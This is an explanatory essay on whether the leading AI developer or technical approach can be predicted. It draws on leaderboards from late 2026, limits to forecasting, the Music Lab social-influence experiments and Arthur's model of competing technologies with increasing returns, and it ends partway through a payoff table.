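# Can anyone predict which AI developer or technical approach will dominate?

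## What dominance means and what it means to be unpredictable

A few companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, chiefly large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and code to write, program and reason. Investors and customers want to know which company will lead. People who work on AI safety also want to know who will lead, because some of their plans will work only if a particular company, system design or group of countries does.

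The favourite has changed quickly. In late April 2026 Axios, in *AI's endless game of thrones*, counted three favourites in well under a year. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, looked unstoppable through the autumn of 2025. Google then became the company to beat when its Gemini models outperformed OpenAI's. By spring Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses after its coding tool went viral. Commentators have continued to disagree. On 26 November the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, paired Anthropic with Google.

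### The contenders in December 2026

Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4) form the leading group, the few developers whose best models are within a few months of the top. Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok), now part of SpaceX, have the money to join them. The main Chinese contenders are Moonshot (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), Zhipu (GLM), DeepSeek and Tencent. Several of these publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run a copy. They trail the leading group by a modest margin. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier.

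Any such list may omit the eventual winner. Axios's *AI race's winner might not yet be born* (2025) gives the example of the mid-1990s browser market, when Netscape and Microsoft fought for what both believed was control of the internet. Google did not yet exist. It released Chrome, now by far the most popular browser, in 2008, but by then smartphone apps were taking over much of the browser's role, so leading the browser market mattered less.

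### Three outcomes under one word

Dominance here means a lead large and lasting enough that rivals no longer shape the outcome. A company can hold such a lead in capability or customers, or by reaching some decisive capability first. Holding one of these leads does not guarantee the others.

The capability lead belongs to the developer whose publicly known model scores highest on a stated measure at a stated date. Both qualifications matter. Within ten days in November 2026, three measures put three different companies first:

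- The testing company Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of its index, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions.
- Visitors to the website Arena, who vote between anonymous answers, preferred Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and put Fable 5.2 seventh, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026).
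- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from eleven fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, in results that Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) published in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

These rankings are compatible because users' preferences, broad test scores and performance in a few lucrative fields are different things. But anyone who bets on "the leader" first has to choose which ranking to use.

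To compare models across years, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch set the scale's arbitrary zero point and units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Harder tests count for more, and scores shift slightly as new results arrive. Developers can tune their models to the tests, which is a weakness of the index as well as of the individual benchmarks. According to Parekh, the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first at about 174 in late November. Leads on this scale have mostly been short. GPT-4 held first place for about a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months.

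Public rankings of AI developers leave out unreleased models, so they may not show who is actually ahead. OpenAI, for example, has disclosed that an unreleased model predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra does.

Leading in customers is a separate kind of dominance, and who leads depends on which customers one counts. Pejic put third-quarter revenue at $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, while ChatGPT still dominated among consumers.

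Much of the concern in AI safety is about the last of the three outcomes, being first to a decisive capability. The usual example is a system that does AI research so well that its owner's technology improves faster than competitors can copy it. A company with few customers could build such a system before one that has led every ranking for years. Public evidence as of December 2026 doesn't show that any developer has this kind of lead, though the secrecy just described limits what we can conclude from that evidence.

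Predicting which technical approach will win is different from predicting which company will. An approach is a system's basic design and training method, such as a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) trained on text. If rival companies share an approach, it wins no matter which of them does. A company can also abandon its approach and survive. Someone could therefore be confident about which approach will win and have no idea which company will, or the reverse.

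### How a small lead can grow

Four terms from economics and sociology describe why early events might decide such a contest.

A technology has *increasing returns* when the more people adopt it, the more the next person gains by adopting it. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly with experience from flying real designs. Hydroelectric power has diminishing returns, because the good dam sites run out. Arthur built his theory of competing technologies on that difference in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

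*Cumulative advantage* is a broader effect in which being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead, whether or not the product improves. A song high in the charts, for example, reaches more listeners because of its position. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed the effect in a 2006 experiment in which the same songs differed in popularity across separate online markets.

*Path dependence* means the outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on the merits of the options. Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Eventually everyone drives on the same side, but a dog running into the road on the first morning might determine which side.

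*Lock-in* can follow, meaning that one option keeps winning because it is ahead, and small differences in quality or price no longer change which one people choose. Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because employers bought it, and employers bought it because typists knew it, so a slightly better or cheaper layout had little chance. Lock-in can be just as strong when the leading option is a good one.

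An industry can have some of these features without the rest. In AI, for instance, business customers have been trying to avoid lock-in. Several executives told Axios that their technical teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch.

Cumulative advantage makes the winner hard to name before the contest starts and easier to name once it is under way. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of forecast. A forecast made in advance has the form "X will succeed because it has properties A, B and C". A forecast based on early results amounts to "X will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today", as when an analyst predicts a film's total takings from its opening weekend. The second kind is usually more accurate, but it is much less useful to someone who has to commit before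 the early results are in. It also works only while early success breeds later success, and the turnover of favourites in 2025 and 2026 is a reason to doubt that this holds for the capability lead.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A forecaster may fail because she knows too little or because nothing she could know yet settles the outcome. Martin and colleagues compare the return of a comet with the roll of a die. Better observations and equations improve a prediction of the comet's return, but even a perfect forecaster can give only a probability for the die and will often be wrong about an individual roll.

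They put the contrast into a simple model. Write a competitor's success as

s = f(q) + ε

where q is skill, meaning every stable quality of the competitor, f is the rule that converts skill into success, and ε is luck. Now suppose that the forecaster knows q and f exactly. Some share F of the variation in success will still remain, and the best possible forecast explains the rest, a share that statisticians write as R² = 1 − F. If skill decides everything, F is 0 and perfect prediction is possible. If luck decides everything, F is 1 and knowledge of the competitors is useless.

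Martin and colleagues tried to predict how widely posts on Twitter would spread. They had far more data than most forecasters get, including how identical content had performed in the past, but their best model explained less than half of the variation. In simulations, a forecaster with perfect knowledge could do much better, but even small errors in judging quality substantially reduced the best achievable accuracy.

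The Twitter figure should not be applied to AI. Researchers can estimate F for posts because there are millions of them, but there is only one AI race, with a dozen serious entrants, and nobody can rerun it to see how often the same company wins.

The ceiling on predictive accuracy also depends on what is being predicted. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) explains that changing the outcome to be predicted changes the irreducible error, whereas a better forecasting method reduces only the error that comes from imperfect learning. Martin and colleagues discuss an earlier Twitter study whose model matched the average size of cascades almost perfectly (R² of about 0.98) but explained only about a third of the variation among individual cascades. In AI, people often conflate three questions: how fast the field as a whole advances, which developers belong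 to the leading group, and which of them is first. These questions need separate answers because success in predicting one is poor evidence of success in predicting the next.

Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that nobody can know when predictions have become as accurate as possible. Forecasters observe only the sum of epistemic error, which better data, measurement or models could in principle remove, and aleatoric error, the randomness that no research will ever capture. An outcome that is hard to predict from today's information may become easy to predict with tomorrow's, so a claim of unpredictability is always relative to the information used. Predictability also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks, since it is easier to predict how a person will vote at the next election than at the third election from now.

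Arthur included the same qualification in his theory four decades earlier. He defined "historical small events" as events outside the observer's knowledge, not as pure chance, and remarked that even dice are predictable to someone with complete knowledge of the world. He claimed that real observers never come close to such knowledge. Even if economists knew all future wars, earthquakes, cartels and technical possibilities, he suggested, their models would still be finite. Some events would be too small to include, and under increasing returns those events could grow until they decided the outcome.

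A workable definition of *inherent unpredictability* is the uncertainty that would remain even if a forecaster knew everything about the competitors and customers at the start. It is a limit on what people can know in advance, whether or not the universe itself is random. There are hints that it is substantial in AI. Anthropic's target for the end of 2026 was $30 billion in annualised revenue, and Axios reported that it got there eight months early, while OpenAI missed its own internal targets for revenue and users. Each company knew its own products and plans better than any outsider could, but targets are not quite forecasts, and two cases are thin evidence.

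### Scoring a forecast

To judge whether anyone can predict the leader, one needs a way to mark predictions that come as probabilities. The standard tool is the Brier score: the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), averaged over all of a person's forecasts. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who gives 80% to the statement that a certain company will lead at the end of the year:

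- the company leads: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- it does not: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A perfect Brier score is zero, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. Because confident errors are penalized heavily, a forecaster who says 80% twice and is right once averages 0.34, which is worse than answering 50% both times.

Inherent unpredictability limits how low even the most skilled forecaster's expected Brier score can be. If an event has probability p given everything knowable at the time, the best forecast is p, and its expected score is p(1 − p), or 0.21 for a 70% favourite.

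The benchmark of 0.25 can also make forecasters look more skilled than they are when a contest has many entrants. Suppose there are five companies, and someone with no information gives each a 20% chance. She scores 0.64 on the winner and 0.04 on each of the four losers, an average of 0.16. To show skill, a forecaster of the AI race therefore has to beat the score from giving each actual contender an equal chance, which is harder than beating 0.25.

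### Why safety work needs an answer

A business that picks the wrong model loses money but can change supplier. Commitments made for safety are often slower to undo. A philanthropic funder may pay for a team that has influence inside one company and none elsewhere. A researcher may spend years on methods for inspecting one type of network that could be of little use if the field moves to another. Governments face the problem on a larger scale when they negotiate access to one company's models, or build an alliance on the assumption that its members will stay ahead. Since GPT-4, no model has held first place on Epoch's index for much more than three months. At that pace, the leading model would change more than a dozen times during a four-year research programme.

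The alternative is a developer-neutral measure, one that helps whichever developer leads, such as shared tests, general laws or published research. It avoids the risk of backing the wrong company, but it may achieve less at the leading company than a team inside that company would. A targeted bet is worth making only if the extra benefit when the chosen company leads makes up for the times when another company does, and judging that requires at least a rough estimate of the chosen company's chance of leading.

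## The Music Lab experiment: the same songs in eight separate markets

Nobody can rerun the AI race, but in 2004 and 2005 researchers at Columbia University reran a contest between pop songs on a website called Music Lab.

Hit songs, books and films sell many times more than the average one, so people in the business should be able to recognise them early, but they routinely fail to. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested whether imitation could explain both the size of hits and the experts' failure to pick them. Economists already had an explanation for the size, that small differences in quality can turn into large differences in sales, but it assumes buyers know which product is best, so it can't explain why experts fail.

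### Eight worlds with one starting point

Most of the 14,341 participants were American teenagers who came from a youth website. Each saw a menu of 48 songs by unknown bands and could listen to any of them. After hearing a song, they rated it from one to five stars and could then download it free. The researchers had left out bands with a sizeable following, and two experts in popular music recognised none of the songs.

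The software sent a random fifth of the participants to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. These participants also saw how often earlier participants in their own world, but not in the others, had downloaded each song. The eight worlds had the same songs and the same kind of listener, and all the download counts began at zero.

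Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent condition. Quality in this narrow sense means what this audience liked when its members couldn't see one another's choices.

The experiment ran twice, with different people. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid, in random order, with the download counts beside them. In experiment 2, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, so the most popular song was the easiest to find.

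### Measuring inequality and unpredictability

A song's market share, m, is its downloads divided by all the downloads in its world. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, the average gap in market share between two songs, scaled so that 0 means equal shares and 1 is the maximum:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / (2S Σₖ mₖ)

Here S is the number of songs. The unpredictability of song i is the average difference between its market shares in two worlds, taken over every pair of worlds (eight worlds make 28 pairs):

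uᵢ = Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ﹥ⱼ₎ |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| / (number of pairs)

where mᵢⱼ is the share of song i in world j. The unpredictability of the whole market, U, is the average of uᵢ over all the songs.

If three songs have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in one world and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in another, their shares differ by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so U = 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. Both worlds contain the same three shares in a different order, so they have the same Gini coefficient, which also happens to be 0.2. An observer who saw only one of these worlds could calculate its inequality but not U, and anyone studying the AI race likewise sees only one world.

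Two groups of 700 people would differ a little by chance even if nobody copied anyone. To find out how much, the researchers split the independent group of about 1,400 into random halves 1,000 times and calculated U for each split.

### What happened to the songs

Participants did follow the counts, and more so when the menu put popular songs first. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, gave these figures:

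| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7,149 | 7,192 |
| Menu in the eight worlds | Grid, random order | Column, most downloaded first |
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Gini coefficient without download counts | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

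Success was more unequal in all sixteen worlds than in the corresponding independent condition. It was also more unequal in every world in experiment 2 than in any world in experiment 1. Salganik and Watts compare this difference to the gap in income inequality between countries such as France and countries such as Peru.

In both experiments, unpredictability was higher in the worlds than in the random splits of the independent group (p < 0.01). It was about 50% higher in experiment 2 than in experiment 1, but that difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). The comparison between experiments is also less clean, because the audience changed from 36% to 74% female. The evidence that imitation makes success less predictable is therefore stronger than the evidence that more imitation makes it even less predictable.

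Quality still mattered. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

The best songs were the least predictable in market share because the gaps between neighbouring songs are much wider at the top of an unequal market. Suppose the top song has 12% of downloads, the third has 6%, the thirtieth has 1% and the fortieth has 0.5%. A song that falls from first to third loses six percentage points, while one that falls from thirtieth to fortieth loses half a point. A bad song has little share to lose and seldom gains much. Measured by rank, songs of middling quality were the least predictable, because their shares were close together and they could move far in either direction. Salganik and Watts concluded that failure is easier to predict than success.

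They also estimated how much knowing listeners' tastes would help a forecaster. They measured a forecast's error by adding up the gaps between predicted and actual market shares across all 48 songs. In experiment 2, predicting an equal share for every song would have given a total error of 0.77. Using the exact shares from the independent condition to predict the shares in the worlds would have given an error of 0.65, only 16% less.

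That figure probably understates what a good forecaster could do, because it is based on one who, in terms of Martin and colleagues' model, knows each song's quality but uses the wrong rule to convert quality into success. Imitation increases the lead of the better songs, and a forecaster who understood this would have predicted larger shares for them.

### A false ranking and a different audience

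If people follow popularity, a song falsely reported as popular might become popular. Salganik and Watts (2008) tested this in *Leading the Herd Astray* with 12,207 participants. Partway through, they inverted the ranking in two worlds. The most popular song swapped download counts with the least popular, the second with the forty-seventh, and so on. New downloads then added to the false counts.

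For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but this didn't hold for the market as a whole. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt later reanalysed the data and found that the best song had recovered from last place. Among the second half of the participants after the swap, it had 75 downloads in one world, against 74 for the song that had taken its place at the top, and 99 against 58 in the other. The swap had favoured the worse song in 20 of the 24 pairs, and in all 20 that song's advantage then shrank. So a false ranking can lift a weak song well above its natural level even while the effect is wearing off.

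The 2009 paper repeated the sorted-column experiment with 2,930 people who were older, more often male and more international. It had only two worlds with download counts, so its estimates are rougher. It also partly overlaps with the 2008 study, since *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets*, the public data release, counts 27,267 participants in the four experiments, about 2,200 fewer than the sum of the published totals.

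Download counts again made success more unequal and less predictable. But unpredictability seemed lower than among the teenagers, and knowing the audience's tastes cut the forecasting error by 38% instead of 16%. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because the new participants in these worlds listened to 7.2 songs each, against 3.5 for the teenagers, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed.

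Different songs won among teenagers and older participants. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight teenage worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of older participants. Predicting a song's success with one audience from its success with the other worked about as well as assuming that every song would get an equal share. It cut the error by 2% in one direction and increased it by 3% in the other. Salganik and Watts call these forecasting results purely suggestive, but the results are still a reason to be cautious about inferring, for example, that the AI company that leads among consumers will go on to lead among businesses.

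### Whether early leads last

In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) poses the most serious challenge to the usual reading of Music Lab, arguing that imitation is normally too weak to keep a worse option ahead permanently.

He reasons that a worse option chosen by a share p of earlier people will keep its lead only if the next person chooses it with a probability of at least p. Suppose that 30% of people would choose it on their own, but by chance 90% of the early choosers did. If newcomers give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, 60% of them will choose it. Once as many newcomers as early choosers have decided, its overall share is down to 75%, so only about 53% of the next group choose it. The share keeps falling towards 30%, so the better option wins even though people copy one another throughout.

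Van de Rijt then split the downloads in each of the original sixteen worlds into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's ranking with the ranking by quality. The later half matched quality more closely in fifteen worlds. In experiment 1, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, about as high as it could be with samples of that size. In experiment 2, where the menu favoured popular songs, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, still short of the benchmark of 0.75. The correction was slower in experiment 2, which ended too early to show whether the correction would finish.

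In experiment 2, which used the stronger form of social influence, the same song came first in seven of the eight worlds. In the remaining world, a song that wasn't especially popular elsewhere stayed ahead of it. Music Lab's measure of unpredictability is based on each song's share of the market, which can vary a great deal even when the winner is the same. Van de Rijt accepts that market shares varied, but he disputes that luck determined the long-run order, except perhaps among songs of similar quality, some of which were still in different orders when the experiments ended.

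To watch the process for longer, van de Rijt asked 5,068 people to make seven choices between two items, such as two wallpapers or two environmental proposals. When people couldn't see others' choices, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular item. He gave that item a false lead of about 93%, then updated the counts as people chose. In all seven cases, the lead disappeared and a majority ended up favouring the other item.

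He got a different result when he showed participants only the options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. Unpopular options often didn't appear at all, and the worse option locked in for two of the seven questions. This suggests that lock-in depends less on people's urge to follow a crowd than on whether they can find and try the alternatives.

### Experiments outside the laboratory

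Music Lab's songs cost nothing and the site existed only for research. Van de Rijt and colleagues had earlier tested the effect of arbitrary early success on four working websites. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a summary from University College London, gives the results:

| Website and early boost | Later success measured | With boost | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
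| Kickstarter: a donation to a new project | At least one more donation | 70% | 39% |
| Epinions: a positive rating of a product review | Readers rate it "very helpful" | 90% | 77% |
| Wikipedia: an award to a very productive editor | At least one more award | 40% | 31% |
| Change.org: a dozen signatures on a petition | At least one more signature | 66% | 52% |

Projects given four initial donations did not attract significantly more than projects given one, and van de Rijt notes that the donations made no detectable difference to how many projects reached their funding goals. In the first petition test, the extra signatures had no significant effect on the overall rate of signing. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated that test with 400 petitions in *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* (2016) and found that more initial signatures led to more later ones, but the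 effect was small.

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) found that artificial positive and negative ratings affect later ratings differently. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, they altered the ratings of 101,281 comments on a news site over five months. An artificial positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25% on average. Users corrected the score after an artificial negative rating.

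Early luck seems to last longer when it brings money or status. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (2025) describes a European grant competition in which applicants who scored just above the funding threshold won about twice as much in later competitions as those who scored just below it, a ratio that stayed roughly constant. Unlike a high place in the charts, which doesn't improve a song, a grant pays for research that may strengthen the next application.

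People may imitate each other much less when they have to pay and have time to choose. In *Songs of a Future Past*, Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018) gave 1,107 participants, nearly all of them university students, ten old American hits that almost none of them knew and enough money to buy two. Participants spent an average of nearly 17 minutes on the task. Neither star ratings nor download counts nor personal recommendations significantly changed any song's market share. Putting the songs in a scrolling list, with only three visible at a time, did change what people listened to, and the top two songs took 45% of the purchases.

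This is the closest of these experiments to a business choosing software, but it can't show that the market was predictable. The counts and star ratings came from the control group, so they pointed towards songs that students already preferred. They also stayed fixed while people bought, so no song could build up a lead by accident. The researchers also supplied the money, which students could spend only on songs.

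### How far the result carries over to AI

Music Lab tested what people choose, so it bears most directly on which developer will have the most customers. The capability lead goes to the developer that scores highest on a test, and popularity can help with that only indirectly. Even for customers, the analogy holds only if AI buyers copy one another, which isn't obvious.

Several features of the AI market should make early luck less important than it was for the songs. The median Music Lab participant listened to one song and downloaded none. A company about to spend millions on AI has a stronger reason to compare its options, and there are only about a dozen serious developers. Benchmarks give it some evidence of quality, although different rankings put different companies first. A Music Lab download stayed in the count permanently, but a company can switch developers later, as the executives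 who told Axios they were avoiding long commitments intend to do.

Developers replace AI models every few months, which can either weaken an early lead or protect it. Songs in the Music Lab didn't change, so early downloads helped them throughout the experiment, whereas a rival AI developer can win customers with its next release. But correcting a misleading lead also takes time. In van de Rijt's experiment, the first hundred people who saw the false counts were still about evenly split, and the better option pulled ahead only later. If a superior AI model becomes obsolete within months, many customers may never try it, and the company with the better-known name will keep them.

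The order among the leading developers is harder to predict because they are close together. Salganik and colleagues expected that songs more similar in quality would produce less inequality but more unpredictability. The evidence for self-correction is of limited help when two developers are level, as Anthropic and OpenAI were on Epoch's index, because van de Rijt's experiment relied on one option that a clear majority preferred. It is therefore more reasonable to expect a weak developer to stay out of the leading group than to expect a particular member of the group to come first.

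Influence between real buyers may also be stronger than in Music Lab. Its participants saw no advertising, reviews or news coverage, all of which the researchers expected to matter a great deal in a real market. AI companies also depend on a few very large investment decisions. Individual quirks partly cancel out among 700 teenagers but may not among a few investors, and a prominent investor can improve a company's chances just by investing. When an employer licenses only one AI assistant, its staff can't easily discover that another is better. This resembles the restricted version of van de Rijt's experiment, in which the worse option sometimes locked in.

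Some of the choosers may also be AI systems. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reran Music Lab with agents built on large language models. As in the original, the agents chose one after another, in separate worlds that started from zero, with and without a menu sorted by popularity. The paper concludes that such agents are prone to herding. The comparison with the teenagers is rough, because the agents recommended songs instead of downloading them and could not choose how many to sample. Still, companies that let AI agents choose their software can't assume the agents will judge independently.

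The largest difference between the Music Lab and AI development is that the songs never changed. When people make products as well as choose them, popularity can affect what they make. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants made images. Those who could see which images were popular tended to build on them and make less radical changes, and the images became less diverse and improved more slowly. AI researchers who can see which technical approach is popular might behave similarly, though an experiment on making images is weak evidence about research on neural networks.

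For AI companies, popularity also brings revenue, which they can spend on computing power and staff for the next model. An early lead in customers, even an accidental one, could then become a lead in quality. Van de Rijt's argument doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the better option stays better while the crowd slowly finds it. He names technologies with increasing returns, the kind Arthur's model describes, as an exception.

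## Arthur's model of competing technologies, and the dispute over its examples

Arthur asked what happens when two technologies compete and each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. He gave his answer in a 1983 working paper. Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

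The model became famous through a few historical examples, above all the QWERTY keyboard, and economists still argue about them. They often conflate the claim that nobody could have known which technology would win with the claim that the winner was worse than the loser, though either can be true without the other. Forecasters of the AI race mainly need to know whether the winner was unpredictable, but most of the evidence economists have collected is about whether it was inferior.

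### Two technologies and two types of adopter

In the model, technologies A and B compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out. Each chooses whichever technology pays more at that moment and keeps it for good. There are two equally common types: R-types naturally prefer A, and S-types naturally prefer B. What they get also depends on how many people have already adopted each technology, nA and nB:

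| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S-type | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here aR is greater than bR, and bS is greater than aS. Each past adoption of a technology adds r to its payoff for an R-type and s to its payoff for an S-type. Returns are increasing if r and s are positive, constant if they are zero, and diminishing if they are negative.

Arthur deliberately kept the model simple. Adopters cannot wait to see which technology pulls ahead. Their payoffs depend on past adoptions, not future ones, so they have no reason to guess what others will do. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers.

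He then imagined an observer who knows every number in the table but not the order in which the two types will arrive. To this observer, each arrival is like a coin toss. The order of arrival represents the "small events" in the paper's title.

### Why one technology takes the whole market

Let d be A's lead, nA − nB. An S-type gives up her natural preference when A's lead more than makes up for it:

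aS + s·nA > bS + s·nB, which means d > (bS − aS)/s

By the same reasoning, an R-type switches to B when

d < −(aR − bR)/r

Between these two thresholds, every R-type raises d by one and every S-type lowers it by one. Since the types are equally likely to arrive, d follows a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler who bets one pound on each coin toss. Once d passes the upper threshold, both types choose A. A's lead can then only grow, and each new adoption gives the next person a stronger reason to choose A. Below the lower threshold, the same thing happens with B.

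A random walk between two such thresholds is certain to reach one of them eventually, so the observer can predict that one technology will take over the market, but not which one.

The odds come from a standard result called the gambler's ruin. Let h(d) be the chance that A wins when its lead is d. The next arrival makes the lead d + 1 or d − 1 with equal probability, so

h(d) = ½h(d + 1) + ½h(d − 1)

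Each value of h is the average of its two neighbours, so h is a straight line. It equals 1 at A's threshold and 0 at B's. With the lead at zero, A's chance is the distance to B's threshold divided by the distance between the two thresholds. Multiplying through by r and s gives

P(A wins) = s(aR − bR) / [s(aR − bR) + r(bS − aS)]

A technology has better odds when the people who like it like it strongly, because it takes a larger deficit to make them leave.

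### A worked example

Suppose that R-types prefer A by 10, S-types prefer B by 6, and each past adoption adds 2 for either type. An S-type switches to A when 2d is more than 6, and an R-type switches to B when 2d is less than −10. Leads are whole numbers, so everyone chooses A once A leads by 4, and everyone chooses B once B leads by 6. (When A leads by exactly 3 or B by exactly 5, one type is indifferent, and these adopters follow their natural preference.)

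A therefore wins with probability 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6. The general formula gives 0.625, because it puts the thresholds at exactly 3 and 5. If indifferent adopters toss a coin, as they do in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, A wins with probability 0.615.

The market locks in after an average of 24 adoptions. Each step of the random walk raises the expected value of d² by 1, so the average number of steps equals the average value of d² at the end. The final value of d² is 16 if A wins, which has probability 0.6, and 36 if B wins, which has probability 0.4, so the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 36 = 24.

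A forecaster who knows everything about both technologies and about what customers want should give A a 60% chance. Her expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, only slightly better than the 0.25 she would get by giving each technology a 50% chance.

Watching the early adoptions helps her more. At any point before lock-in, A's chance of winning is (d + 6)/10. If A gets two adoptions ahead, its chance is 0.8 and her expected score improves to 0.16. But stronger returns leave her less time to watch. If each adoption added 4 instead of 2, A would still win with probability 0.6, but lock-in would come after only 6 adoptions on average.

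The near-useless forecast also depends on an even balance between the types. Suppose that 60% of arrivals are R-types. The walk now drifts towards A, and the gambler's-ruin rule for unequal odds gives

P(A wins) = (1 − q⁶)/(1 − q¹⁰), where q = 0.4/0.6

This is about 0.93, and the forecaster's expected Brier score falls to 0.07. So increasing returns make the winner unpredictable when the contest starts out close, but they can make the result almost certain when customers' tastes modestly favor one side.

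### Constant, diminishing and increasing returns

Arthur compared the three kinds of returns on four properties:

| Property | Constant returns | Diminishing returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient: adopters do not pass over options that would have paid more | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Flexible: a small subsidy or tax can still change some future choices | No | Yes | No |
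| Predictable: the observer can forecast market shares with an error that shrinks to zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ergodic: different orders of arrival lead to the same market shares | Yes | Yes | No |

With constant returns, adopters always choose the technology they initially prefer. Chance still creates a gap between the technologies, but it grows only with the square root of the number of adoptions. After 10,000 adoptions, a typical lead is about 100, which gives the leader 50.5% of the market. With diminishing returns, both types of adopter choose the trailing technology once the gap is large enough, so the gap stays within fixed limits. In both cases, each technology's market share approaches half.

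A locked-in market is inflexible because the subsidy needed to revive the losing technology grows with each adoption of the winner. In the worked example, when A has just locked in with a lead of 4, an S-type gains 2 by choosing A, and a subsidy slightly above 2 would bring her back to B. Fifty adoptions later, the subsidy would have to exceed 102. Arthur also warned governments against trying to hold two such technologies in balance, because a small subsidy does nothing and a large one drives out the technology that had been ahead. He thought a government with a clear favourite should tilt the contest at the outset, though that means picking the favourite when least is known about it.

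Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) argue that a market can break out of lock-in only if some third force upsets the balance between the market and the technology.

### How both technologies can survive

Lock-in depends on returns that keep rising. In the worked example, if past adoption could never add more than 5 to a payoff, no lead could overcome even the S-types' preference of 6, and the two technologies would split the market forever. Arthur expected a similar split once engineers have learned most of what there is to learn about both technologies. He also noted that if the thresholds move apart fast enough as the market grows, the random walk may never reach them.

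Lasting differences in what adopters need have the same effect when they outweigh any advantage a technology can gain from being more widely adopted. Arthur's example is cotton spinning, in which two machines, the ring and the mule, shared the market until the 1920s. The ring worked only with a narrow range of cotton grades. The mule was less efficient but could handle a wider range, so the better choice for a manufacturer depended on the cotton it could get.

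Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008), in *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, object that Arthur's two sharply divided types of adopter are unrealistic, since most people care only a little which of two similar products they use. They simulated 500 adopters whose preferences followed a bell curve and who were influenced by other people's choices from the start. Such a market has no fixed threshold for lock-in, because an adopter with an unusually strong preference can always arrive and choose the technology that is behind. They therefore define lock-in as the point at which the market has become sufficiently unlikely to go back to equal shares. They found that lock-in does not occur without returns that continue to stabilise the lead.

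Early events can also have a lasting effect on how a market divides without any competitor taking all of it. A simple Pólya urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls settles down, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. After the first few dozen draws, the final share is fairly easy to predict. If AI customers behaved like this, nobody could have predicted at the start how they would divide among the developers, but it would be wrong to expect a monopoly.

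### Could foresight rescue the better technology?

Arthur used a second set of payoffs to show that a market can choose badly. This time all adopters are alike:

| Previous adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 34 |

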